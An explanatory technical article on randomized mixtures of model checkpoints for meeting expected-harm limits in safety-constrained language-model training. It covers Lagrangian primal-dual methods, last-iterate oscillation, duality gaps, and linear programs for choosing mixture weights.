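# Deploying Mixed or Randomized Policies to Meet Safety Constraints

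## Safety constraints, Lagrange multipliers and mixed policies

A randomized policy is a decision rule that makes some choices by chance, with probabilities its designer fixes in advance. The idea is old in control theory and operations research, and it came into AI safety through the training of language models under a limit on harmful output. This training produces a long series of intermediate models. For many of the usual methods, researchers have proved only that harm stays within the limit on average over the series, but companies normally release just the last model.

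Suppose a developer tolerates two harmful responses per thousand and has saved two models from a training run. The earlier model produces one harmful response per thousand. The final model is more helpful but produces three, which exceeds the limit. May the developer deploy both and flip a fair coin to choose which one answers, given that this would meet the limit on average?

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, see two drawbacks in deploying a model drawn at random from those produced during training. The developer has to store every intermediate model, and the safety limit holds only on average over the draw, so any single model may violate it badly. The usual alternative is to deploy the last model, which has not been proven to meet the limit. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment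 via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that this is the model companies deploy and that a guarantee about the average is often not enough for it.

### The constrained problem

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) instead treat the text so far as the input and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the output. The two descriptions are consistent, since multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response.

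A reward r(x, y) measures how helpful a response is, and a cost c(x, y) measures how harmful it is. Write R(π) for the average reward of a policy π and C(π) for its average cost. Both averages run over the prompts and over the policy's own random choice of response. The developer's problem is then:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

The inequality is an expected-cost constraint, and b is the limit. A policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible. Control theorists study a more general version, the constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy acts repeatedly, each action affects the next situation, and each kind of cost has a limit on its total over time.

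Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this formulation to language-model training. They started from a stricter requirement, that no response should score as harmful. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they limited the average instead. Both models in the example would fail the stricter requirement, as would any mixture of them, so the coin toss could comply only because the limit is on the average.

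### A price on violations

The standard way to solve the problem is to move the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives in this form:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·(C(π) − b)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how much average reward can be traded for a lower average cost. At λ = 5, training trades up to five points of average reward for a one-point cut in average cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, describes multipliers as conversion factors that merge several scores into one.

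Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the training run has to find it. After each change to the policy, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − b))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises if the current policy exceeds the limit b and falls if the policy is below it, though never below zero. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. The policy after each round is called an iterate, and a saved iterate that the developer could deploy is called a checkpoint.

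*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a small example of the alternation, using Pythia-70m, a tiny model by current standards. The algorithm samples responses, updates the multiplier λ, scores each response as r − λc, and makes one update to the model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Dai and colleagues instead update the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimate C(π) from a moving average of recent costs.

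Dai and colleagues compared an adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, pushed one objective too far at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier. This is modest evidence, because the comparisons used a single 7-billion-parameter model and were judged by GPT-4. But it fits the theory. A fixed weight has no connection to the limit b, so a developer who chooses one learns only afterwards how much harm it allows.

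### Reward models, cost models and drift

In language-model training, the reward and the cost are outputs of trained models. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, with a wider gap when the preference is more certain. RLHF then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

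Dai and colleagues had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, and an annotator who must give one verdict has to trade these off privately. The annotators also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones.

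One more term is standard. A model that chases a learned score without restraint can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. The charge is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the full problem, with π₀ here for the reference model:

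maximize R(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this training, starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after the third round. Although this final model did well in testing, Li and colleagues list Safe RLHF among the methods that have no guarantee for the last iterate.

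The limit also applied to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 95.62% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still be more harmful than the developer intended. Mixing policies does not correct the cost model's errors, because the same model scores every policy in the mixture.

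### Four meanings of "random" and "averaged"

The guarantee on the average applies to random draws among models, but not to token sampling, weight averaging or content-based routing. These four methods are easily confused in discussions of randomized deployment.

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. C(π) already takes this into account, so one checkpoint that samples its words is one policy with one expected cost. The sampling settings are part of the policy, though. Dai and colleagues trained at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but for their plots of reward and cost they had each model always pick the most likely token. Strictly speaking, those are different policies, so meeting a cost limit under one setting doesn't guarantee meeting it under the other.

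A mixture policy assigns a probability to each policy in a set, and the system draws one and then follows it. Its expected cost is exactly the weighted average of its members' costs, so an even draw between the two models in the example gives ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 harmful responses per thousand, right at the limit. Reward averages the same way, so if the earlier model scores 60 for helpfulness and the final one 80, the even mixture scores 70. The standard theorems are about mixtures of this sort. In Lu and colleagues' version, the mixture gives equal weight to all T iterates of a training run, and after enough rounds it comes within a chosen error ε of both the best achievable reward and the limit.

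Averaging the two policies' results is valid only if the system follows whichever policy it draws to the end. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a controller that tosses a biased coin between two policies at every step, and they warn that its long-run behaviour is not simply the average of the two, because each policy's action changes the situation the other faces. A system that switched between two language models at every token would have the same problem. It would produce text that neither model would have written, with a level of harm that nobody had measured.

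Weight averaging combines several checkpoints into one new network by averaging their parameters. It involves no randomization, and the company has a single model to serve. But a network's outputs are not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging a network with a safety cost of 1 and a network with a safety cost of 3 may produce one with a cost of 2, 1 or 5. The proofs often show convergence "on average over the iterates", which means averaging the policies' response probabilities, not their parameters. Li and colleagues point out that the training objective is concave over the space of all policies (an averaged policy does at least as well as the average of its members) but not over a network's parameters. A developer who averages weights therefore has to test the result as a new model.

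Routing, or choosing a model by the content of the request, need not involve chance either, and companies already do it for safety. The expected harm depends on which requests go to which model, so routing works better than a coin toss when the developer can tell which requests lead to harm. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from chemistry questions, which make up a tenth of the traffic. Sending those questions to the earlier model and everything else to the final one reduces the total to one harmful response per thousand, and 90% of requests still get the more helpful model. The even coin toss gives the more helpful model to only half the requests and allows twice the harm.

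### Why the best policy may have to randomize

Without constraints, a Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy, because in each state some action is at least as good as all the others and the policy can always take it. Under an expected-cost constraint, the best policy may need to be stochastic, a result that Lu and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes. A deterministic policy still does just as well in some problems, such as those where the limit does not bind.

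*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states. In the right state, the agent has no choice to make and earns +1 on both the objective and a second score, which must average at least zero. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing on either score, or move, which earns +1 on the objective and −1 on the second score. If the agent starts in the left state 80% of the time and only the first step counts, always moving earns 1 on the objective but averages −0.6 on the second score, which violates the constraint. Always staying satisfies the constraint and earns 0.2. Moving a quarter of the time brings the average second score to exactly zero and earns 0.4, twice as much as the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint.

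Beutler and Ross explain such cases when there is a single constraint. As the multiplier rises, the cost of the policy that is best for that multiplier never increases, but it can fall in jumps as one deterministic policy replaces another. If the limit lies inside a jump, no multiplier yields a deterministic policy that meets it exactly. At the multiplier where the jump occurs, the policy just above the limit and the policy just below it are equally good, and choosing between them at random with the right probability meets the limit exactly. The best policy under the constraint is therefore either a single deterministic policy or a random choice between two. Knowing the right multiplier does not settle which policy to use, since the policy that breaks the limit looks as good at that multiplier as the mixture that meets it. This is one reason why the last model of a training run can fail when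 the average succeeds.

The best policy needs very little randomness. For limits on long-run average cost, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a policy with K constraints never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to derive a similar bound for assigning patients to treatments. If this result carried over to a language model, where a state is the text so far, a policy with a single harm limit would need to randomize at no more than one of an astronomical number of texts. Unless that text accounted for a large share of the traffic or the harm, a developer who could choose any policy would lose almost nothing by choosing one that never randomizes.

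Real developers cannot choose from every possible policy. The developer in the example has two checkpoints, and the only compliant checkpoint scores 60, while the mixture scores 70. Altman's theorem is weak support for deploying a mixture of language models. The better argument is that developers have only a few checkpoints, with large gaps between them. Having more checkpoints to choose from would weaken this argument.

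The theorem does not require several models either. The blog post goes through the proof that policies that depend only on the current state, and may randomize there, can reach the optimum. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) works in the other direction, treating a random choice inside one policy as a draw among several policies that differ only at that point. For single responses, a model that gave each response the weighted average of its probabilities under the checkpoints would behave exactly like the mixture. Such a model exists in theory, but a developer would still have to train a network to match it. Language models are also stochastic for a separate reason. With the KL penalty, Li and colleagues' formula for the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier scales each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows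 with the response's score, so every response that the reference model could produce keeps some chance of appearing.

According to the blog post, it is often hard to persuade people to accept randomization. If chance determines what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable and whether anyone can reproduce or explain the outcome. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help make the outcome reproducible, but they don't resolve the concerns about accountability and explanation. However, the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomized one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

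## Why the guarantee covers the mixture and not the final model

The problem arises even when a training run can produce only two models. Checkpoint A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and responds harmfully to 4% of prompts. Checkpoint B scores 0.6 and never responds harmfully. The developer allows harmful responses to at most 1% of prompts, so only B complies.

With harm written as a fraction, each checkpoint's Lagrangian is a straight line in the multiplier λ:

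L(A, λ) = 1.0 − λ·(0.04 − 0.01) = 1.0 − 0.03λ

L(B, λ) = 0.6 − λ·(0 − 0.01) = 0.6 + 0.01λ

Training at a given multiplier λ produces whichever checkpoint has the higher Lagrangian, which is A when λ is below 10 and B when λ is above 10. At 10, both have a Lagrangian of 0.7, because each percentage point of harm subtracts 0.1 and A's four extra points cancel its 0.4 lead in helpfulness.

A developer who draws A a quarter of the time and B otherwise gets 1% harm and a helpfulness of 0.7. At λ = 10, this mixture has the same Lagrangian value as A or B alone, which is the kind of tie that Beutler and Ross describe, so no multiplier makes the mixture the unique optimum.

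For any λ, the higher of the two Lagrangians is an upper bound on the helpfulness of a compliant policy, because a compliant policy's Lagrangian is at least as high as its helpfulness. The right multiplier is the one that gives the lowest such bound, which is 0.7 at λ = 10. The best single checkpoint that complies reaches only 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is the duality gap, the distance between the best value of the constrained problem and the value found through the multipliers, and it closes if the developer is allowed to mix checkpoints.

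Training against a stricter limit does not remove the tie. The crossing point depends only on the differences between the checkpoints, so it is still 10 at a limit of 0.5%. The best mixture at that limit uses A an eighth of the time, but training still produces either A or B.

### A run that never settles

Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size η is 30. Each round that produces A raises the multiplier by 30 × 0.03 = 0.9, and each round that produces B lowers it by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. The first twelve rounds all produce A. After that the run repeats the same four rounds forever:

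| Round | Multiplier | Model produced | Harm | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.9 | A | 4% | +0.9 |
| 13 | 10.8 | B | 0% | −0.3 |
| 14 | 10.5 | B | 0% | −0.3 |
| 15 | 10.2 | B | 0% | −0.3 |
| 16 | 9.9 | A | 4% | +0.9 |

After 1,000 rounds, training has produced A 259 times, and the average harm over all rounds is 1.036%. A model drawn uniformly at random from the 1,000 rounds therefore almost meets the 1% limit on average. But round 1,000 produced A, which causes four times the permitted harm. If training had stopped one round later, the final model would have been B, which complies but is 0.1 less helpful than the best mixture. More training brings the average closer to 1%, but the model keeps switching between A and B. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 10 but wouldn't stop the switching, because even a multiplier slightly below 10 produces A.

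The last round does give a good estimate of what the developer could achieve. If the run ends on A with a multiplier of 9.9, the Lagrangian is 0.703. If it ends on B with a multiplier of 10.2, the Lagrangian is 0.702. Both are close to the true optimum of 0.7, although A breaks the limit and B scores only 0.6. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for neural networks, that the Lagrangian of the final model and final multiplier is close to the best achievable value. The paper stresses that this does not show the final model to be near-optimal, or even approximately compliant. Recovering such a model from the solution for the multipliers is a separate problem called primal recovery, which the paper describes as a fundamental limitation of duality in general.

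### From the multiplier's regret to a bound on the mixture

The theorems about mixtures rest on a short argument about the multiplier. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives a complete version. The argument is easiest to follow with the constraint written as a limit on cost, C(π) ≤ b. In round t, the algorithm finds the best policy π_t for the current multiplier λ_t, then updates the multiplier, keeping it between 0 and a ceiling U. Let v_t = C(π_t) − b be the violation in round t, which is negative when the cost is below the limit, and let G be the largest possible value of |v_t|.

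The first step compares the multipliers that the algorithm used with some fixed λ between 0 and U. The regret is the extra amount that the fixed λ would have charged for violations over the whole run:

regret(λ) = Σ (λ − λ_t)·v_t

Each update changes the squared distance between the current multiplier and λ by a known amount:

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² − 2η(λ − λ_t)·v_t + η²G²

Adding this up over T rounds cancels all the distances except the first and the last. The first is at most U², and the last is a square, so dropping it is harmless. What remains is

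regret(λ) ≤ U²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

With the step size η = U/(G√T), the right-hand side equals UG√T. The total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the regret per round shrinks to zero.

The second step uses the fact that π_t was the best response to λ_t. Let π* be the best compliant policy, mixtures included. Its Lagrangian at λ_t is at least R(π*), because it has no violation to pay for, and the Lagrangian of π_t is at least as high. Hence

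R(π*) − R(π_t) ≤ −λ_t·v_t

Now add λ·v_t to both sides, sum over the rounds and divide by T. The average reward and average cost of the iterates are exactly the reward and cost of the uniform mixture, here written π̄. The result holds for every λ from 0 to U:

[R(π*) − R(π̄)] + λ·[C(π̄) − b] ≤ UG/√T

Setting λ = 0 shows that the mixture's reward is at most UG/√T below the optimum. Setting λ = U bounds the violation. A mixture that exceeds the limit may earn more reward than π*, which makes the first bracket negative, but the excess is at most λ* times the violation, where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The violation is therefore at most UG/((U − λ*)√T).

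In the example, G is 0.03 and λ* is 10. With a ceiling of U = 20 and 10,000 rounds, the mixture exceeds the limit by at most 0.06 percentage points and loses at most 0.006 in helpfulness. Halving these errors takes four times as many rounds.

The proof bounds only the sum of the violations, not v_T, the violation in the last round. The sum can stay small even if individual violations remain large. In the table above, the violations repeat as +3, −1, −1 and −1 percentage points, which cancel exactly every four rounds, however long the run lasts. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues therefore outputs the uniform mixture instead of its last policy. They also prove that training against a tighter limit can satisfy the original limit with no error, but the output is still a mixture.

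Chamon and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. If the developer draws one of the networks from the run uniformly at random, the expected violation is at most the error from limited data plus a term that shrinks as 1/(ηT). The A/B run follows the same pattern. Its violations add up to the final multiplier divided by the step size, which is 10.8/30 = 0.36. Dividing that by 1,000 rounds gives the excess of 0.036 percentage points.

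### Why the iterates of a neural network cannot simply be averaged

In convex problems, the developer can average the models into one instead of storing and serving many. A function is convex if its value at an average of several points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. If the cost is a convex function of the model's parameters, the averaged model's cost is no higher than the average cost of the iterates, so the mixture's guarantee also applies to the averaged model. The same holds for the training loss. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, credit this solution to earlier work by Nedić and Ozdaglar and note that non-convex problems require randomization instead.

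The cost of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks with the same behaviour, and therefore the same cost, can produce a network that behaves differently. For example, a network might have two hidden units that each multiply the input by a weight and replace negative results with zero, with an output that is a weighted sum of the two units. If the input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the network's behaviour the same. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives zero for every weight, so the averaged network returns zero for every input. Drawing one of the two networks at random avoids this problem because the system always runs a network that came out of training.

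In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion for policies that act over time. Averaging enough of the run's policies recovers optimal behaviour, but they think that finding one set of parameters for that average is a difficult problem in itself.

### Gradient steps circle the solution

Checkpoints A and B are an extreme case, since a real model changes gradually and can behave partly like each. Gradual change does not cure the problem, however. Let p be the probability that the model behaves like A, and let training adjust p in small steps. The best policy has p = ¼ and the best multiplier is 10. Writing p = ¼ + x and λ = 10 + y, the Lagrangian simplifies to

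0.7 − 0.04xy

Training changes x to raise this expression and y to lower it. The solution, x = y = 0, is a saddle point, where changing x or y alone brings no improvement. This is a bilinear game because the expression is linear in x and linear in y. Li and colleagues use the general form of this game to show how the last iterate fails.

With step size α and σ = 0.04, simultaneous gradient steps give

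x ← x − ασy and y ← y + ασx

If the model is too harmful, x is positive and the multiplier rises. The high multiplier pushes x down, but the multiplier is still too high when x reaches zero, so the model becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls too far, and the model becomes harmful again. The eigenvalues of this update, which describe how each step stretches and rotates the pair (x, y), are 1 ± iασ. The imaginary part produces the rotation, and the magnitude, √(1 + α²σ²), is greater than 1, so every step also moves the pair further from the solution. At ασ = 0.1, the pair completes a full circle in about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the solution than it began. In the A/B example, this continues until p reaches 0 or 1.

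If ασ = 1/√T for a run of T steps, the run keeps circling the solution without reaching it, and its distance from the solution grows by at most 65%. The average position over the run, however, approaches the solution at a rate of 1/√T. Lu and colleagues plot the same oscillation for a standard primal-dual method in a bandit problem with two options, where their own method settles.

The bilinear game is too pessimistic in one respect, because it omits the KL penalty that language-model training normally includes. Adding a penalty of (β/2)x² to the example damps the rotation, and the path spirals inwards if the steps are small enough (ασ² < β). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty gives the policy a unique best response to each multiplier. But the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier, and the standard theorem on gradient steps requires curvature in both the policy and the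 multiplier. A network's objective is also not concave in its parameters, so the damping in the example is not guaranteed for a network. The standard method therefore does not rule out oscillation, though the theory does not predict it for every safety-constrained language model.

### A problem that no fixed multiplier solves

The failure in the A/B example could be due to the duality gap, which exists because only two models are available. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a problem with no duality gap in which the multipliers still fail to identify the right policy.

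An agent moves between three places. From the central place R0, it must go to R1 or R2. From R1 or R2, it can either stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. The solution is to toss a fair coin between the two available moves at every step, which divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

Multipliers turn the two requirements into rewards. Each step at R0 earns 1, each step at R1 earns λ₁ and each step at R2 earns λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R0 as often as possible, which is half the time, so at least one of the other places gets less than its third. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at R1 permanently, and likewise at R2 if λ₂ is the larger. The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Every place then earns the same, so every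 policy is optimal, including one that never visits R2. These multipliers give the correct best achievable value, ⅓, but they don't identify which policy achieves it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the multiplier updates on this problem for 1,000 episodes of ten steps. The probability of staying at R1 jumped between 0 and 1 as λ₁ crossed 1, and neither value solves the problem. No single episode met the requirement exactly, but the average over all episodes did.

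They then replaced the exact best response with gradient steps, which is closer to how developers train large models, and ran 400,000 episodes. The policy still switched back and forth, but with a long delay. In the stretch they plotted, λ₁ crossed 1 at around episode 382,000, but the policy did not switch until around episode 390,000 because it had to be relearned for the new multiplier. Meanwhile, the multiplier overshot, which made the temporary violations larger. A developer who stopped training during those 8,000 episodes would have saved a policy that still violated a constraint even though its multiplier had already risen.

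Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such a tie must arise whenever the best policy has to randomize, because the unconstrained problem at the optimal multiplier also has a deterministic solution.

### How often real training breaks the limit

Elenter and colleagues measured how often the iterates of an actual training run satisfied the constraints. They trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend. The network had two layers with 64 nodes and was trained for 400 iterations. The fairness constraints required that when only a person's recorded gender or race was changed, the average change in the prediction, measured as a KL divergence, stay below 0.001.

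Accuracy settled about halfway through the run, but compliance with the constraints did not. From then on, the model violated each constraint but one in 30–45% of iterations, and it violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown. A developer who stopped training at a random iteration after that point would have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of getting a model that satisfied every constraint.

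The 85% is partly due to having several constraints. If four constraints each failed 35% of the time, independently, at least one would fail 82% of the time. The same would apply to language-model developers who set separate limits for different kinds of harm. A run could meet each limit fairly reliably but rarely meet all of them at once.

The figure counts violations but does not measure their size, which was small in this experiment. Elenter and colleagues compared the final network with a randomized predictor that drew a network from the run for each prediction. The two had similar accuracy, and the final network's constraint violations were never far from those of the randomized predictor. The violations also shrank by up to a factor of ten as the model's capacity increased. Chamon and colleagues also report that primal recovery did not seem to be a major issue in their experiments on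 fairness and robustness. If a limit tolerates small excesses, the last iterate may well be good enough, but a developer has to test the model to find out, because the proof does not cover the last iterate. The COMPAS network is also tiny compared with a language model, and its constraints concern predictions about individuals, not open-ended text, so its results are weak evidence about how often violations would occur in safety training or how large they would be.

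### Language-model methods that inherit the problem

The proofs for mixtures assume that each round finds the best policy for the current multiplier, or nearly the best. Training a large language model that thoroughly for every multiplier would take a great deal of computation. Safe RLHF instead makes a few gradient updates to the model, adjusts the multiplier and continues. Li and colleagues classify it as a coupled primal-dual method, along with constrained versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. These methods change the objective while the model is still adapting to it, and none has a guarantee for the last iterate, even under the favourable assumption that training can choose freely among all policies.

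The mixture can also lose its guarantee when training updates the model and the multiplier together. Chamon and colleagues note that neither of their theorems holds for these coupled updates, although they saw good results when the two updates ran at different speeds. Lu and colleagues cite other researchers' proofs of mixture guarantees for some coupled methods, but those methods use policy updates such as the natural policy gradient, not the PPO updates that Safe RLHF uses. A company that saved every iterate of a Safe RLHF run and deployed a uniform mixture would therefore still have to measure the mixture's harm.

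Two other approaches separate the updates to the model and the multiplier. Multi-shot methods train the model close to its optimum before each change in the multiplier, which takes more computation and still solves the inner problem only approximately. One-shot methods calculate the multiplier in advance from a formula for the ideal policy, so the updates don't alternate and the models don't oscillate. But the formula describes the best of all possible policies, and Li and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to reproduce it, so the trained model may still miss the limit.

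Oscillation in a coupled method can be hard to see in the usual training plots. Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier for the first round of Safe RLHF alongside a moving average of the cost. A moving average over four rounds of the A/B run would read exactly 1% from round 15 onwards, while the model itself alternated between 0% and 4%. A smooth cost curve therefore can't rule out oscillation, though it isn't evidence that the Safe RLHF models oscillated. To check, a developer would need to evaluate individual checkpoints near the end of the run.

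Dai and colleagues evaluated one model from each of their three rounds (Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3) and did not offer a mixture of iterates or a proof of convergence. The theorems average over the iterates within a single training run, so drawing one of the three Beaver models at random would not produce the mixture they describe. Each Beaver model is the end product of a separate run, with a newly trained cost model, additional prompts and the previous round's model as its reference. Dai and colleagues released the data and training code for all three models, so other researchers could repeat a round, save its iterates and measure how far the last one departs from the average.

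## Building a mixture and assigning requests to its members

The usual way to run a mixture is to draw one saved policy uniformly at random and keep to it, as *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) does. But early iterates are often poor, and a uniform draw selects them as often as the good ones. A developer can do better by using a short calculation to choose which iterates to keep and how often to use each. The developer then has to run the chosen models side by side and assign each request to one of them, either at random or by a fixed rule that imitates random assignment.

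### Choosing the weights

Suppose a run left T saved iterates. The developer gives each one the same test prompts and records its average reward R_t and average cost C_t. If p_t is the probability of using iterate t, the best weights solve this problem:

maximize Σ p_t R_t subject to Σ p_t C_t ≤ b, Σ p_t = 1 and p_t ≥ 0

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses it as a second stage after training. By then it no longer matters that a neural network's cost is a non-convex function of its parameters, because the program uses only two numbers for each iterate. The uniform mixture is one of the options, so if it meets the limit, the solution is at least as good as the uniform mixture on the test prompts.

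The solution also needs at most m + 1 iterates when there are m limits on harm, however many the run saved. The program has T unknowns, and one of its optimal solutions lies at a corner of the set of allowed weights, where at least T of the conditions hold as equalities. The requirement that the weights add up to one supplies one equality, and the harm limits supply at most m. The remaining equalities, at least T − m − 1 of them, each set a weight p_t to zero, so at most m + 1 iterates have positive weight. If harm is strictly below a limit, that limit supplies no equality, so a developer with five limits, only two of which bind, needs at most three models.

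With a single limit, the mixture has at most two members. If it has two, one has a cost C_L below the limit and the other a cost C_H above it, and the weight on the more harmful one is

p = (b − C_L)/(C_H − C_L)

For checkpoints A and B, this gives (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = ¼. The program reduces the 1,000 rounds of that run to two files and lowers the mixture's harm from 1.036% to exactly 1%.

Adding a checkpoint can improve the mixture only if it scores higher than a mixture of the existing checkpoints that causes the same harm. Suppose the run had also saved a checkpoint that causes 2% harm. An even mixture of A and B causes the same harm and scores 0.8, so a new checkpoint that scores 0.75 does not help. If it scores 0.9, the best mixture at the 1% limit is half B and half the new checkpoint, with no A, and it scores 0.75.

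When there are several limits, a mixture can meet all of them even if none of its members does. For example, one checkpoint might give dangerous chemistry advice in 2% of its responses and never leak personal data, while another leaks personal data in 2% of its responses and never gives dangerous chemistry advice. If the limit is 1% for each kind of harm, an even mixture meets both limits, but the company has deployed two models that each fail a safety test. A linear program doesn't rule out this solution, so a developer who objects to it has to set a maximum harm for each member and remove the checkpoints that exceed it before solving.

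The program also treats measured rates as exact. With 10,000 test responses per checkpoint, a measured harm rate near 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The optimizer tends to pick checkpoints whose measurements were favorable by chance, and it normally uses the whole limit, so the mixture's true harm rate will often exceed that limit. Cotter and colleagues therefore advise setting the limits somewhat stricter than required. A developer should also measure the chosen members again on fresh prompts.

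Sometimes the developer knows that one policy is safe but has little data on a better candidate. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) starts a two-member mixture with all its weight on the safe policy, then raises the candidate's weight α in steps as evidence comes in, keeping the mixture feasible at every step. The formula above shows how much evidence each step requires. If the safe policy never causes harm and the developer knows only that the candidate's harm rate is at most 10%, a 1% limit allows α = 10%. Once testing lowers that upper bound to 4%, α can rise to 25%.

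### The reduced mixture against the best single checkpoint

Cotter and colleagues tested whether a mixture outperforms a single classifier by enough to justify the extra effort. They trained classifiers for seven tasks, three on public datasets and four from Google, under constraints on error rates and on differences between groups. For each task, they compared the reduced mixture with the uniform mixture, the last iterate and the best single iterate. To find the best iterate, they ranked all iterates by error and by worst constraint violation, then chose the one whose worse rank of the two was best.

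The table gives their results on test data for the training method with the strongest theoretical backing. Violations are in percentage points, and a negative number means the classifier met every constraint with some margin.

| Task | Error, reduced mixture | Error, best iterate | Worst violation, reduced mixture | Worst violation, best iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.51% | 9.32% | 0.19 | −0.41 |
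| Income (Adult) | 14.32% | 14.40% | 5.59 | 1.54 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 31.74% | 31.25% | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Matching business listings | 19.83% | 16.96% | 8.98 | 17.06 |
| Cutting off result lists | 35.57% | 35.32% | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Recognizing map queries | 29.97% | 29.97% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Filtering search results | 32.39% | 31.86% | 1.30 | 1.56 |

The best single iterate violated the constraints about three times as much as the mixture on COMPAS and almost twice as much on business listings, but it was also more accurate on both tasks, so it made a different tradeoff. On bank marketing, it was more accurate than the mixture and violated the constraints less. For map queries, the linear program put essentially all its weight on the best iterate, so the two solutions were identical.

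The mixture looked better than the best iterate on the training data, which the program had used to set the weights. The mixture's worst violation was zero or negligible in six of the seven tasks, while the best iterate exceeded the limits by 2.8 points on COMPAS and 6.8 points on business listings. Much of this advantage disappeared on new data. On the Adult test data, the mixture violated the constraints by 5.59 points, no better than the 5.55 points for a model trained without constraints. Cotter and colleagues note that one of the Adult constraints relied on only 345 positive training examples.

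They conclude that the best iterate often works as well as the mixture, and they recommend it as one of two practical options. The last iterate was strictly worse than the best one on the test data in four of the seven tasks. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of saving checkpoints without randomizing. The models were small classifiers, though, the largest with about 94,000 parameters. How well the result carries over to language models depends on how much the saved checkpoints differ. With only A and B to choose from, the mixture is clearly better.

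### Storing and serving several models

A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 1,000 iterates fill 14 terabytes. A two-member mixture needs only 28 gigabytes, which largely resolves Lu and colleagues' storage objection. During training, the developer still has to store candidates until they have been tested, but can delete any that is both more harmful and less helpful than another. Choosing the best single iterate requires the same temporary storage.

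Running the models costs more than storing them, because each must be loaded into the memory of a running server. A company with four identical servers could load A on one and B on the other three, which takes about as much hardware as serving a single model. A small company with one server would have to buy a second or keep swapping models. In both cases, engineers must test, monitor and repair two models.

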